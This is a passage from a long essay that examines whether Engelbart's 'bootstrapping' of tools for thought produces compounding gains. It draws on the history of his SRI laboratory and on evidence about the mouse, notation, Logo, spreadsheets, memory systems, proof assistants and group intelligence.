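In both cases the teams with the latest tools pull ahead of the control group, so their gains feed back into their work. But they keep improving at a constant percentage rate only in the first case. To show steady compounding, the researchers would therefore have to check whether the rounds were getting longer, as well as whether the teams beat the control group. When counting the weeks in each round, they would have to include any time the teams spent learning to use their new tools.

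After each round, both groups would solve new problems without the tool and explain their solutions. If the teams built tools faster each round while their members could explain less, the gains would be compounding in the system as a whole but not in its members' understanding. The researchers would have to prevent the teams from adopting better tools from outside, because a new commercial model could speed up both groups halfway through.

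Nobody appears to have published an experiment with all these parts. Kumar and colleagues' experiment had repeated rounds, a control group and a test without help, but the participants never built anything. The full experiment would be expensive because it would occupy several teams of skilled people for most of a year. Researchers could start more cheaply by extending an ordinary trial of AI help for programmers. After the usual tasks, both groups would build a tool for the next set of tasks, and the researchers would record how long the tool took to build and how much it helped.

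## What happened in Engelbart's own laboratory

The history of Engelbart's laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center at SRI, is the closest thing to such an experiment. From the mid-1960s until 1977, its members built tools and used them to build the next ones. They had no control group and did not time each round of toolbuilding, but they left a large archive and some careful measurements of the mouse's performance.

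### Money, people and machines

Engelbart sent out many proposals before anyone funded a laboratory. One agency turned him down because it thought he could never hire enough good programmers so far from the centres of computing. He tells the story in his 1985 history, *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*.

Licklider's office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began funding Engelbart in early 1963, but Licklider asked him to use a computer in Santa Monica over a data link, and the first year produced little. The minicomputer at Engelbart's end cost more than $100,000. When it crashed, the staff had to reload the program and their files from paper tape. Robert Taylor, a psychologist then at NASA, found the extra money that saved the project, and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center later funded it too.

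Engelbart put the staff at about 18 in 1969 and 45 by 1976. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) gives some 30 people by 1969, and *Douglas Carl Engelbart* (Barnes, 1997) gives a peak of about 35. The disagreement matters because we need to know the size of the staff to tell whether output per person rose.

### Working in NLS

The laboratory's main product was NLS, short for oN-Line System. It stored every document as an outline in which each statement had its own address. Users could view only the first line of each statement, only the top two levels, or only statements containing a certain word. They could also insert a link to any passage in any file and jump to it.

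A user in Engelbart's laboratory pointed with a mouse in one hand and typed short commands with the other on a keyset, a pad of five keys pressed in combinations, like chords on a piano. A skilled user who noticed a wrong letter elsewhere on the screen could correct it with three strokes of the keyset and a flick of the mouse. Engelbart's children learned the chords in under a week. SRI tried to test whether computer-aided training helped people learn the keyset, but everyone learned it so fast that the groups did not differ.

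By 1970 the staff also had the Journal, a permanent, numbered archive of their messages and documents. Engelbart required every entry to be recorded, because he expected people to save too little if given a choice. One member could never bring himself to submit a memo, and another objected so strongly to the rule that he may have left sooner because of it. After a year or so, nearly everyone used the Journal routinely.

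Engelbart showed NLS to the public on 9 December 1968, at a computer conference in San Francisco. He sat on stage for 90 minutes with his screen projected 20 feet wide behind him. A telephone line carried his commands to the computer at SRI, 30 miles away, and two microwave links carried the pictures back. He sorted a shopping list into categories, followed links, and worked on the same text as a colleague whose face appeared in a corner of the screen. About 17 people helped run the demonstration.

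Engelbart wrote that he and his staff used no features made specially for the 1968 demonstration. *The Engelbart Hypothesis* (Landau and Clegg, 2009) prints a note by Bill English, the engineer who made the event work, saying that the video conferencing, multiple windows and networking were "simulated". Both statements can be true if Engelbart meant the text system, since the staff produced the split screens with cameras and video mixers. They began designing real windows for NLS the following year.

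### Using NLS to build NLS

The best-documented cycle of bootstrapping came around 1970, when the laboratory moved NLS to a larger computer, the PDP-10. The programmers wrote the new version using the old one. They converted it into PDP-10 code with a program that ran on their existing machine, then sent it over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, to a PDP-10 at the University of Utah. They could write, send and debug the code from the same workstation. Engelbart recalled, without giving figures, that they finished in "remarkably short time", and he credited the network as well as NLS.

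A second case is Tree Meta, a program for making compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. The staff wrote a description of a new programming language, and Tree Meta generated its compiler. They used Tree Meta to create most of their other languages and to move NLS from one machine to the next. One of those languages was for defining the commands that users saw, so the staff could change them without rewriting the underlying program. This is close to what Engelbart planned in 1962, since each improvement made a whole class of later improvements easier.

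Using their own product could also slow the staff down. In the 1970s the laboratory began serving outside customers, who reached NLS over the network through cheaper terminals. Engelbart's team gave up its fast displays and built-in graphics to use the same service. This was a good way to find out what annoyed customers, but it left the team with worse tools for its own work.

### What nobody measured

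The Doug Engelbart Institute's *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ* claims that this way of working brought "dramatic gains" and an accelerating pace of innovation, but it cites no measurements. To support the claim, the laboratory would have needed data such as the hours its programmers spent on comparable changes in 1966, 1970 and 1974. It would also have had to separate the effect of NLS from that of faster computers, since the PDP-10 would have helped any programmer. No one tested whether members understood hard problems better with NLS than without it.

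A list of the laboratory's inventions is weak evidence of whether its gains compounded. Between 1969 and 1976 the staff added windows, electronic mail, a help system, shared screens, new graphics and a box that let ordinary terminals use a mouse. But by Engelbart's figures the staff grew two and a half times in those years, which could account for growing output without any compounding. The most famous inventions, the mouse and links, date from when the laboratory was small, but this does not prove that progress slowed, because people remember the inventions that other companies copied.

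### The mouse and the limits of the hand

The laboratory did measure how well people could point at a screen. In *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation*, English, Engelbart and Berman (1967) compared the mouse with a light pen, a tablet, joysticks and other devices. A user started with a hand on the keyboard, reached for the device, moved a marker to a target on the screen and selected it. The computer recorded the time and the errors, and the researchers added a penalty to account for correcting mistakes.

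Experienced users were fastest with the mouse, while people new to the system did better with the light pen. The staff left the other devices attached to the workstation for some months and removed them once everybody was choosing the mouse. English and his colleagues concluded that differences in raw speed and accuracy mattered less than how easily the hand could reach the device, what else the hand had to do, and how tired it got. This is a small example of the H-LAM/T model, since the value of the artifact depended on the work around it.

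A later experiment at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which English had by then joined, shows how much room for improvement was left. Card, English and Burr (1978) had well-practised students select text with four devices. "Reaching" is the time the students took to move a hand from the keyboard to the device.

| Device | Reaching (seconds) | Positioning (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Errors |
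|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.36 | 1.29 | 1.66 | 5% |
| Joystick | 0.26 | 1.57 | 1.83 | 11% |
| Text keys | 0.32 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 9% |
| Step keys | 0.21 | 2.31 | 2.51 | 13% |

Card and colleagues then compared the mouse with the bare hand. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts had found that the time people need to hit a target rises with the logarithm of its distance divided by its width. For a target of size S at distance D, positioning the mouse took, in seconds,

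T = 1.03 + 0.096·log₂(D/S + 0.5).

A target 1 centimetre wide and 8 centimetres away therefore took about 1.33 seconds, and one twice as far away about 1.42. Each doubling of difficulty added 0.096 seconds, which is close to what Fitts and others measured when people moved a hand or a stylus with no computer involved. Card and colleagues concluded that positioning time with the mouse was almost as short as it could be. Most of that time was needed by the eye and hand, and a better mouse could not shorten it.

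Later experiments qualify this conclusion. Most found the mouse somewhat slower relative to the hand. Ostroff and Shneiderman (1988) report that touch screens were the fastest device in every study that included one, and that one study found the light pen faster than the mouse. A different kind of device can therefore save some time, although the hand still has to move.

So one of the laboratory's best tools reached a human limit within about fifteen years. The mouse was also only 9 per cent faster than the joystick, though it halved the errors. If someone spends a tenth of her working day pointing, even a device that took no time would make her only 11 per cent faster. Engelbart would have looked for the next gain higher up the capability hierarchy, in how people write and argue, but he had no comparable measurements of writing or arguing.

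### The decline

In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run the Network Information Center, the information service for users of the planned ARPANET. He hoped those users would be the next group to adopt NLS and help improve it. His staff were unhappy about the decision, and most ARPANET users wanted only a library. The users also had simpler electronic mail, so the mail system in NLS never caught on outside the laboratory.

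The service took up much of the staff's energy. In *Coordinated Information Services for a Discipline- or Mission-Oriented Community*, Engelbart (1972) called the job of keeping it reliable every minute a "soul-wrenching burden" for people who wanted to explore. Richard Watson, one of his managers, wrote in January 1972 that researchers elsewhere regarded the laboratory and its information center as "somewhat of a joke". In October 1973 Watson named a deeper problem: his colleagues tended to see the network's needs in terms of NLS and so sometimes missed what users needed. Engelbart had chosen to start with people who built tools for themselves, which made it easy to learn what toolmakers wanted but apparently harder to learn what other users wanted.

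Working in the laboratory was tiring too. According to Barnes, the system changed every six to eight months, and the staff had to keep learning new roles and methods while also being the subjects of the experiment. In 1972 Engelbart divided them into groups that had to meet every week for at least two hours to discuss personal and organizational development. Members complained that the goals were unclear and that Engelbart worked out his ideas alone and then surprised them.

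Some members then took up Erhard Seminars Training, a commercial self-improvement course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald treat the conflict that followed as the beginning of the collapse. Their main source for this conflict is a lightly fictionalized account by Jacques Vallée, who later stood by it in an interview. In *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's book on the laboratory, Bernstein (2024) finds this reliance uncomfortable but notes that the group's electronic records support the account.

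English and Jeff Rulifson, who had helped create NLS, left for PARC in 1970 and 1971, and others followed. They took much of NLS with them. *Designing Interactions*, a book on interface design, calls NLS the foundation of PARC's Alto, an early personal computer with a graphical display. But PARC's designers wanted a machine that people could use right away. They kept the mouse, paired it with an ordinary keyboard and stopped relying on the keyset.

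Bardini and Friedewald write that ARPA stopped its funding in 1974. Engelbart dated the end to 1977, but said that from 1974 the money increasingly paid for goals that other people had set. In 1977 SRI transferred the system to Tymshare, which rented out time on large computers. Tymshare renamed the system AUGMENT. The staff shrank to about a dozen, and eventually Engelbart was alone with the software. Tymshare's new owner, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, took over the software in 1984. AUGMENT ran on big shared machines, and it lost business as personal computers spread.

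### Why did it stop?

The Doug Engelbart Institute blames rival ideas such as office automation, artificial intelligence and personal computers for closing off Engelbart's funding, and says that innovation stopped only when the money ran out. Engelbart likewise thought that buyers neglected methods and training, and he complained that people did not want what they had never had. But he was less willing than the Institute to blame others, and wrote in 1985 that it isn't the market's fault if someone tries to sell it something it isn't ready for.

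If this explanation is right, the laboratory should have been getting faster until its funding failed, and well-trained outside groups should have made large gains. The laboratory did send trainers to its customers, but nobody published a comparison of the customers' work before and after training. The explanation also fits the timing poorly, because Watson was already reporting outsiders' contempt in 1972, while the laboratory still had funding. The loss of funding may have been partly a result of the laboratory's troubles.

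Bardini and Friedewald put more weight on what Engelbart asked of his users and staff. If they are right, we would expect newcomers to choose simpler tools even when these did less, and people who had to keep relearning their own system to wear out. Both happened. The keyset was probably not the main obstacle, since Engelbart thought five hours of practice was enough to start using it with the mouse. The commands and methods were harder to learn, and he wrote in 1972 that the skills required would become "very extensive and sophisticated". The departures to PARC are weaker evidence than they seem, because a well-funded new laboratory would have attracted good engineers anyway.

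Neither explanation shows whether the loop had strong returns, and a third possibility is that it never did. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this question in 2008. If returns were weak, even willing, trained and well-funded insiders should have improved in steady or shrinking steps. The best period to check is from about 1969 to 1973, and nothing in the published accounts from those years suggests that the rounds of improvement were getting faster. This counts somewhat against strong compounding. If the staff had become ten times as effective as their competitors, as Joe imagined in 1962, sponsors would have found that hard to ignore. But the laboratory did not measure its gains, so one would expect the evidence for them to be weak.

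The demands on users therefore seem to best explain why NLS did not spread, but how strong the returns were remains an open question. Historians could learn more about the returns from the Journal, which preserved tens of thousands of numbered entries, and from the large collection of Engelbart's papers in Stanford University's library. If the entries are complete enough, historians could compare how many days similar repairs to NLS took over several years, from the report of a fault to its correction, adjusting for the number of programmers. This would show whether the staff got faster at improving their software, but not whether they understood more.

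In *Evolving the Organization of the Future*, a paper for a 1980 symposium, Engelbart (1982) proposed starting the plan again with specially trained teams of five to ten people. He still held that changes in skills, methods and roles take much longer than changes in equipment and matter more.

Thirty years later, someone asked Engelbart how much of his programme other people had carried out, and he answered, half-jokingly, "3.6%". The remark is reported second-hand in *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*, by Knowledge Federation, a group that tries to put his ideas into practice. The account also says he died in 2013 feeling that he had failed. By then hundreds of millions of people were using a mouse and clicking on links, so he must have considered these a very small part of what he had proposed.

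## Later tools for thought: notation, spreadsheets, programming and memory systems

Matuschak and Nielsen (2019), who design tools for thought themselves, report that when someone asked Engelbart in 2006 how much of his vision people had achieved, he answered "about 2.8 percent", a joke he seems to have made more than once. By then many people outside his laboratory had built tools for thought, often without drawing on NLS, so their work offers a wider test of the compounding claim. A tool may give its users a one-off gain or open up problems they could not tackle before, but it would count as bootstrapping only if it made the next tool easier to build.

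### Notation

IBM mathematician Kenneth Iverson gave the best-known argument that notation is a tool for thought when he received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (Iverson, 1979) quotes the philosopher A. N. Whitehead, who held that a good notation frees the brain for harder problems and "in effect increases the mental power of the race".

Place-value numerals are a good example. Matuschak and Nielsen point out that adding 72 and 83 uses the fact that 2 + 3 = 5, and so does adding 27 and 38, where the 2 and 3 stand for tens. A child who knows the sums up to 9 + 9 can therefore add numbers of any length.

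Iverson complained that mathematical notation lacks universality, because the same symbols mean different things to different authors and in different subjects. Programming languages are unambiguous, and a computer can run them, but he found most of them much worse to think with than mathematical notation. He wanted to combine the advantages of both in APL, which he had devised for writing and teaching several years before anyone ran it on a computer. He said a good notation should make it easy to express the ideas that come up in a problem, suggest related ideas, hide detail, need only a small vocabulary and be suited to formal proofs.

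One of his examples is a triangle of atoms with one atom in the top row, two in the next and so on down to five. In APL, ⍳5 produces the list 1 2 3 4 5, and +/ adds up a list, so +/⍳5 gives the total, 15. The symbol ⌽ reverses a list, and adding ⍳5 to ⌽⍳5 gives 6 6 6 6 6, five sixes, or 30. This is twice the total, so the total is 5 × 6 / 2, and for N rows it is N × (N + 1) / 2.

These expressions also suggest related ones. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives ×/⍳5, which is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, or 120. Replacing +/ with +\ gives the running totals, 1 3 6 10 15. Their sum, 35, is the number of atoms in a pyramid whose layers are triangles of one to five rows.

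Iverson gave examples but ran no experiments, and a gifted mathematician's examples are weak evidence of what APL does for other people. There is some experimental evidence that the look of symbols affects reasoning. In 2007 David Landy and Robert Goldstone reported that people made more mistakes in algebra when the spacing of an expression conflicted with the order of operations, as in "a+b × c+d". This supports the first half of Engelbart's Neo-Whorfian hypothesis better than his demonstration with a brick tied to a pencil did, though the study measured errors and not whether notation helps people form new ideas.

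The history of mathematics is better evidence that notation opens up new problems, but it offers little evidence that each advance quickly led to the next. According to *Language as an intellectual tool* (1991), Fibonacci taught Europeans in 1202 to understand a negative number as a debt. Another 400 years passed before anyone drew the number scale as a line, and 250 more before the mathematician Sylvester showed how absurd it was to call certain numbers "imaginary". These dates trace only one idea, and other notations developed faster. APL itself remained a minority language, but its way of operating on whole lists survives in widely used numerical software such as NumPy.

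### Programming as a medium

Unlike paper, a computer can simulate what an equation describes and let the reader try changes. In 1977 Alan Kay and Adele Goldberg, of PARC's Learning Research Group, called the computer a "metamedium" because it can simulate any other medium. They hoped to give everyone a Dynabook, a personal computer the size of a notebook. Since nobody could build one yet, they tested their programming language, Smalltalk, with more than 200 users on larger machines.

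One user simulated a hospital and could see from the queue of patients that the emergency department had too few staff. A twelve-year-old girl wrote her own painting program and later taught Smalltalk to younger pupils, one of whom designed a more elaborate program, which is bootstrapping on a small scale. But Kay and Goldberg chose which projects to describe and had no comparison group.

They had taken encouragement from Logo, a programming language for children that Seymour Papert of MIT helped to create. A child gives commands to a "turtle", a robot or a marker on the screen that draws as it moves. A child who has drawn a square with 90-degree turns might try 60-degree turns for an equilateral triangle, since its corners measure 60 degrees, but the turtle starts to draw a hexagon. By working out that the turtle has to turn 120 degrees, the child may discover that the turns in a trip around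 any simple shape add up to 360 degrees. Papert expected children who taught the turtle this way to learn about their own thinking too, and to carry habits such as planning and correcting errors into other subjects.

Pea and Kurland (1984), in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, tested this at a private school in Manhattan. In their first study, 16 of 32 pupils learned Logo, spending about 30 hours programming over the year. Twice, four months apart, each child used a classroom map to plan the shortest route for one person to do six chores, such as watering the plants and washing the blackboards. A good plan required splitting the chores into steps and regrouping the steps by location, much as a programmer breaks up a problem.

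Both groups improved, and the programmers did not do significantly better at either age. Among the younger children, the programmers' last plans in the second session averaged 86 for efficiency and the non-programmers' averaged 67, but the first-session scores had been 70 and 47, so the programmers' lead had not grown. The programmers may have been better planners to begin with, since Pea and Kurland selected them partly for how much time they had already spent on Logo. With only eight children in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. A second study with 64 pupils, who planned the chores by giving commands to a robot on a screen, again found no difference.

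Education Week (1983) reported that Pea saw his results as contradicting most of what educators were saying about Logo. The results count against the claim that children pick up general planning skills by exploring a programming language on their own. The teachers had followed Papert's advice and given little direct instruction, so the studies did not test whether programming helps when someone also teaches the thinking skills. Pea and Kurland thought it very plausible that it would. Papert later objected to asking what Logo does to children, because he thought the results depended on the culture in which they used it. Engelbart would probably have agreed, but the objection makes Papert's original prediction much harder to test.

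Later reviews are more favourable. In 1991 Liao and Bright combined 65 studies and found an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 539 results from 105 studies and found an average benefit of 0.47 on skills other than programming. The benefit was largest for creative thinking (0.73) and mathematics (0.57), while literacy did not benefit (−0.02).

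The benefit was 0.64 when the comparison group received no special teaching but only 0.15 when it did some alternative activity, so most of the average benefit may come from extra attention or from having something new to do. Longer courses, some as long as 120 hours, brought no larger benefit than short ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that programming gradually reshapes how a person thinks, although Scherer and colleagues compared different studies rather than assigning pupils to courses of different lengths.

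Programming is obviously valuable to people who build tools, because most new tools are programs. The girl with the painting program could start building a better one even if programming had not taught her to plan chores more efficiently.

### Spreadsheets

Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, in 1979. Until then, a bakery owner who wanted to know how a rise in the price of flour would affect her annual profit had to rework every figure that depended on that price. With VisiCalc she could change one number and watch the rest of the budget change. She could then try ten prices, or see what would happen if she closed on Mondays. This removed much of the kind of clerical work that had limited Licklider's choice of problems.

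Whether people made better decisions is less certain. In 1994 Jeffrey Kottemann, Fred Davis and William Remus described experiments in which people planned production for a simulated factory. Those who could try "what if" calculations believed this helped, but they planned no better than those who could not.

Spreadsheets also made it easy to make mistakes. Ray Panko reviewed field audits of working spreadsheets and reported in 2008 that nearly nine in ten contained errors. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson audited 50 more and found errors in 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of formula cells, depending on what they counted as an error. Even a low rate matters in a large spreadsheet. If each formula independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas has about an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. But Powell and colleagues later found that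 many errors had no effect on the results, so errors did less damage than the share of spreadsheets containing them suggests.

An owner who inherits a spreadsheet may also act on its results without understanding the model behind them. Spreadsheets helped people who built their own models a great deal and let them ask new questions. They helped much less in building the next tool, because writing a better spreadsheet program is mostly a programming problem. Today's spreadsheets can do far more than VisiCalc, but a user from 1979 would still recognize the grid of cells and formulas.

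### Dynamic pictures

Bret Victor, a former interface designer at Apple, wanted to give programmers and scientists the same immediate response that a spreadsheet gives an accountant. In his 2012 talk *Inventing on Principle*, he showed a video game in which a character must jump through a narrow gap. Normally a programmer would change a number in the code, run the game to test the jump, and repeat until it worked. Victor's screen showed the jump's whole path as a trail. As he changed the number for gravity, the trail bent, and he stopped when it passed through the gap. He argued that people should be able to see what a system does instead of having to simulate it in their heads.

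Victor presented demonstrations, and there seem to be no controlled tests of whether his designs help people understand more. Research on simpler animations gives modest support. In 2007 Tim Höffler and Detlev Leutner combined 26 studies and found that people learned about 0.37 standard deviations more from animations than from still pictures. In 2002 Christopher Hundhausen, Sarah Douglas and John Stasko reviewed 24 experiments with animations of computer algorithms and found a significant benefit in fewer than half. What students did with an animation mattered more than what it showed, which favours Victor's emphasis on letting people change things.

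In *Tools for thought*, Matuschak considers usability studies helpful "on the margin" but rarely transformative, and thinks the most valuable insights are often about what kinds of things people can make at all. Looking for such insights is a reasonable way to choose what to build, but any claim that the result improves understanding still needs to be tested.

Scientists have widely adopted a related form, the computational notebook, which mixes text with code that the reader can run. Matuschak and Nielsen describe one in which the computer scientist Peter Norvig simulated people trading at random. He found that the long-run distribution of wealth depended mainly on the rules for trading and hardly at all on the starting distribution. A sceptical reader can edit a few lines and look for a starting distribution that does change the outcome. Readers who do this must draw their own conclusions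 about a new case, which is part of comprehension. But they have to choose to make the effort. Matuschak and Nielsen were also disappointed by how little authors had made of the form.

### Memory and notes

Matuschak and Nielsen suspected that people often fail to understand a hard subject because they can't remember its basic terms. They compare a student of quantum mechanics who is unsure of every third symbol to someone trying to write a sonnet in French with a vocabulary of 200 words. Their website Quantum Country uses what they call a mnemonic medium. An introductory essay there on quantum computing contains 112 questions, which readers answer as they go and again in later review sessions. Correct answers postpone the next review, first to five days, then two weeks, a month and eventually several months. A wrong answer brings it forward.

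Readers who had reviewed every question six times had typically answered each one correctly after a gap averaging 54 days. The reviews took about 95 minutes in total, or 51 seconds per question, on top of roughly four hours of reading. Matuschak and Nielsen saw exponential returns in these data because the gap grew by more with each review, but their own schedule set the gaps. As they acknowledge, readers might have remembered just as well if the first review had come two months later, in which case there would have been no exponential rise. The figures also leave out readers who gave up before the sixth review.

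An informal comparison avoids some of these problems. On eight of the questions, accuracy fell from 91 to 87 per cent among 25 readers who had to wait at least two weeks before reviewing, and rose from 89 to 96 per cent among 16 who reviewed as usual. This is decent evidence that the reviews helped people answer those questions, but it does not show whether they could solve a new problem in quantum computing. One reader reported following a technical talk for 40 or 45 minutes when he had expected to be lost after ten, which is closer to what one would want to measure.

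The evidence for the underlying method is much stronger. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage and then either read it again or write down what they could remember. After five minutes the students who had reread it recalled more, but after a week they recalled 42 per cent of it, while those who had tested themselves recalled 56 per cent. Hundreds of other experiments show that spreading practice over time also improves memory. In 2018 Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard combined 122 experiments on whether the benefits of testing carry over to different questions or situations, and found an average gain of 0.40 standard deviations. So testing improves retention, and the benefit extends somewhat beyond the practised answers.

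There is far less evidence for programs such as Roam and Obsidian, in which users link their notes to one another much as Bush's memex user linked documents. Their admirers often cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who credited much of his large output to about 90,000 linked cards. But Luhmann might have been prolific with any system, and nobody counts the people who kept similar card files and wrote little. There seem to be no controlled trials of whether linking notes leads to better thinking. The nearest evidence, a 2011 study by Karpicke and Janell Blunt, is discouraging. It compared students who drew diagrams linking the ideas in a science text with students who practised recalling it. A week later, those who had practised recall did about 50 per cent better on a test that included questions requiring inference. But the students drew their diagrams in one study session, while a collection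 of notes may be useful mainly after years of work.

Gains from memory could in principle build on each other within one person, since people learn new facts more easily when they can attach them to what they already know. But each new question adds to the time spent on reviews. Matuschak and Nielsen hoped that building memory systems would lead to original discoveries about memory, which would in turn improve the systems. They said that Quantum Country was not yet producing deep enough ideas for this.

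### Proof assistants

In one documented case from mathematics, a formal tool changed what its users understood. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for help checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem was the foundation of a new approach to analysis, and its proof was so intricate that Scholze was not completely sure of it. A group led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge, which Scholze had named the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They used Lean, a proof assistant like the one Gonthier used for the four-colour theorem. They verified the most difficult part within about six months and finished in July 2022.

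Checking this proof also helped mathematicians understand it, which had not happened with the four-colour theorem. While preparing it for Lean, Commelin found that a simpler construction could replace a piece of complicated theory. Scholze wrote that he came to see that the proof works because one step turns a problem about real numbers into a more manageable one about integers. He had struggled to hold all the parts of the proof in his head at once. Lean displayed the current goal and the facts available for reaching it, so its users could concentrate on one step at a time.

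Lean's contribution is difficult to separate from that of the people involved. Commelin's group asked Scholze many questions, and a sufficiently patient reader might have asked the same ones without Lean. But few readers are that patient, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap. Scholze can presumably explain the idea without the program, so he retains his gain in understanding.

Proof assistants also come closer than most of these tools to speeding up their own development. Mathematicians add definitions and proofs to a shared library that later projects can build on. The current version of Lean is written largely in Lean, so its developers benefit from their own improvements. To find out whether these gains compound, someone would have to check whether proofs of similar difficulty take fewer hours to formalize each year, after allowing for the growing number of contributors and for help from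 AI.

### Why has progress been slow?

Matuschak and Nielsen begin from their disappointment that computers have changed thought less than language and writing did. Bernstein, in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, replies that this is the wrong standard and that even Engelbart never claimed so much. Engelbart came close to claiming it, because he described the computer as the next step after speech and writing. But Bernstein is right that an invention can be very valuable and still fall far short of writing.

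Matuschak and Nielsen blame economics first. A new tool for thought is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so its inventor captures little of the benefit, and companies invest less than the tools are worth to society. Adobe, for example, spent heavily on its drawing program Illustrator, and then smaller competitors, Sketch and Figma, reproduced many of its best features. Video game companies' new interfaces can be copied too, but the companies can afford to invent them because most games earn their money within months, before copies do much harm, whereas a tool for thought takes years to master.

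They also argue that good tools usually come from people doing original work on serious problems. Papert meant Logo to immerse children in the ideas of differential geometry, the study of curved shapes. Yet as far as they know, no professional in that field uses Logo, so they doubt that it contains the field's most important ideas. Matuschak adds in *Tech industry culture rarely produces transformative tools for thought* that deep research requires a slower pace than the industry allows.

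The history of these tools partly supports those arguments. Mathematicians working on their own problems helped build Lean's library, and Norvig wrote his notebook to answer a question of his own. VisiCalc is mixed evidence. Competitors copied it, and Lotus 1-2-3 overtook it within a few years, as the economic argument predicts. But the prospect of being copied had not stopped its inventors, and the copies were better than the original.

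The rival explanation is that people have already made the easy gains. Software companies have plenty of money and many talented employees, so someone would probably have found any other tools as valuable as the spreadsheet. Matuschak and Nielsen concede that nobody can rule out that people have already found the most important tools, but they answer that humanity "just hasn't really tried very hard yet". Their evidence is that small, determined groups such as PARC and Engelbart's laboratory made rapid progress. This evidence is weak, because the first groups to enter a field would also make rapid progress if the easiest discoveries came first.

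Both explanations could be true, but they imply different results from funding. If underinvestment is the main problem, steady public or charitable funding for toolmakers who work alongside researchers should produce major tools at about the rate of the 1960s and 1970s, whereas if the easy gains are gone, it should produce mostly small improvements. Interest has grown lately, mainly because of language models. The 2025 workshop that Tankelevitch and colleagues summarized received more than 70 submissions. This renewed interest will not settle the question, because a powerful new technology could bring another round of easy gains whichever explanation is right about the past.

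## Collective IQ: shared knowledge stores and improvement communities

Most of the later tools for thought serve one person at a time, but Engelbart came to believe that the individual was too small a unit. In his 2003 talk, he argued that solutions to problems such as hunger and terrorism come from people working together. He therefore thought computers help most when they let people collaborate on problems too large for one person.

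His laboratory had moved in that direction in stages, from the individual to the project team and then to a community spread across a network. In 1972 Engelbart gave two reasons for the last step. He argued that a costly service is worth more when it replaces an air fare and a two-day trip than when it replaces a walk down the hall, and that people take up new methods more readily after trying them with a more advanced colleague. These reasons concern travel costs and adoption, so they don't show that a group's understanding can grow faster than a person's.

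### One flood, followed through the cycle

Engelbart wanted to raise Collective IQ, his term for how well a group develops, integrates and applies knowledge on hard problems. He called this work CoDIAK, short for the concurrent development, integration and application of knowledge. One group he advised was a network of disaster-response organizations whose members struggled to find and use information held in one another's systems.

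Suppose a river floods three districts and relief trucks keep arriving at closed bridges. The agencies collect gauge readings, drivers' calls and anything else that comes in from outside, which Engelbart called intelligence. An engineer reports that the Mill Road bridge will carry cars but not trucks, and a dispatcher agrees to send the trucks through the hills. Their exchange belongs to the dialogue records. The route map and delivery plan that everybody works from are knowledge products.

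The engineer develops knowledge by inspecting the bridge. Someone integrates it by changing the map, linking the change to her report and withdrawing the old route. The truck drivers apply it, and a driver who finds a landslide on the hill road starts the process again. This happens for dozens of roads at once. If nobody integrates the engineer's report, the agencies still have it on file, but the dispatcher on the next shift will send a truck to the bridge.

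The map, the records and the links between them form a dynamic knowledge repository. *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999), the transcript of a talk Engelbart gave with his former colleague Jeff Rulifson, compares it to a constantly updated handbook and contrasts it with a digital library. Engelbart had proposed an earlier version of the idea in 1972, a "Community Handbook" of a field's working hypotheses, standards, terms and supporting arguments, which members would keep challenging and revising. His daughter Christina Engelbart notes in her preface to *Toward Boosting Our Collective IQ* (Engelbart, 2011) that he coined the term "dynamic knowledge repository" some time after 1995.

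Engelbart knew that integration takes labour. In the conversations that Landau and Clegg published, he suggested a new profession, the "Certified Public Logician", whose members would keep a repository complete and traceable, much as accountants keep a company's books. Part of their job would be to show how arguments fit together, such as when a conclusion rests on three separate claims, one of them disputed. A chronological list of messages does not show this structure.

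After the flood, the agencies might discover that bridge reports took an average of six hours to reach the map, mostly because they were waiting for a supervisor's approval. They decide that two independent reports will be enough, and in the next flood the delay falls to two hours. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Member NICs* defines an improvement community as any group that works together to improve a capability, so medieval guilds would qualify. An improvement community becomes a networked improvement community (NIC) when it also works on its own tools and practices. The agencies would do this if they noticed that one district's lessons took a year to reach the others and set up a shared record of trials to shorten that time. The Institute's *Building Blocks for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* recommends that such groups try every new tool on themselves first.

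Engelbart expected even competitors to share C work, the work of improving how they improve. In 1992 he listed questions they would have in common, including how much to budget for improvement, how large a pilot project should be and how to measure a pilot group before and after a change. Members would lend staff in rotation, and the staff would do most of the work from their home organizations so that those organizations would learn from it. But Rulifson said in 1998 that although a few professional bodies and government agencies had joined Engelbart's Bootstrap Alliance, companies had a hard time starting pilot projects.

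### Is Collective IQ a measurable trait?

Engelbart thought an observer could judge an organization's intelligence from outside by how well it understood events, how quickly it made plans and how much it learned. He listed questions to ask but never turned them into a scored test. He also suggested using a group's repository to measure its understanding. This would be risky, because a group may have an excellent handbook that nobody reads.

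People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize with a general factor. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether groups have such a factor too. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and had each group solve puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgements and negotiate over limited resources. In the first of two studies, one factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18 per cent.

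The factor also predicted how well groups would later play draughts against a computer. It correlated only weakly (about 0.15) with the average intelligence of the members. Groups scored higher when members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when more of them were women, and when members shared the talking more evenly.

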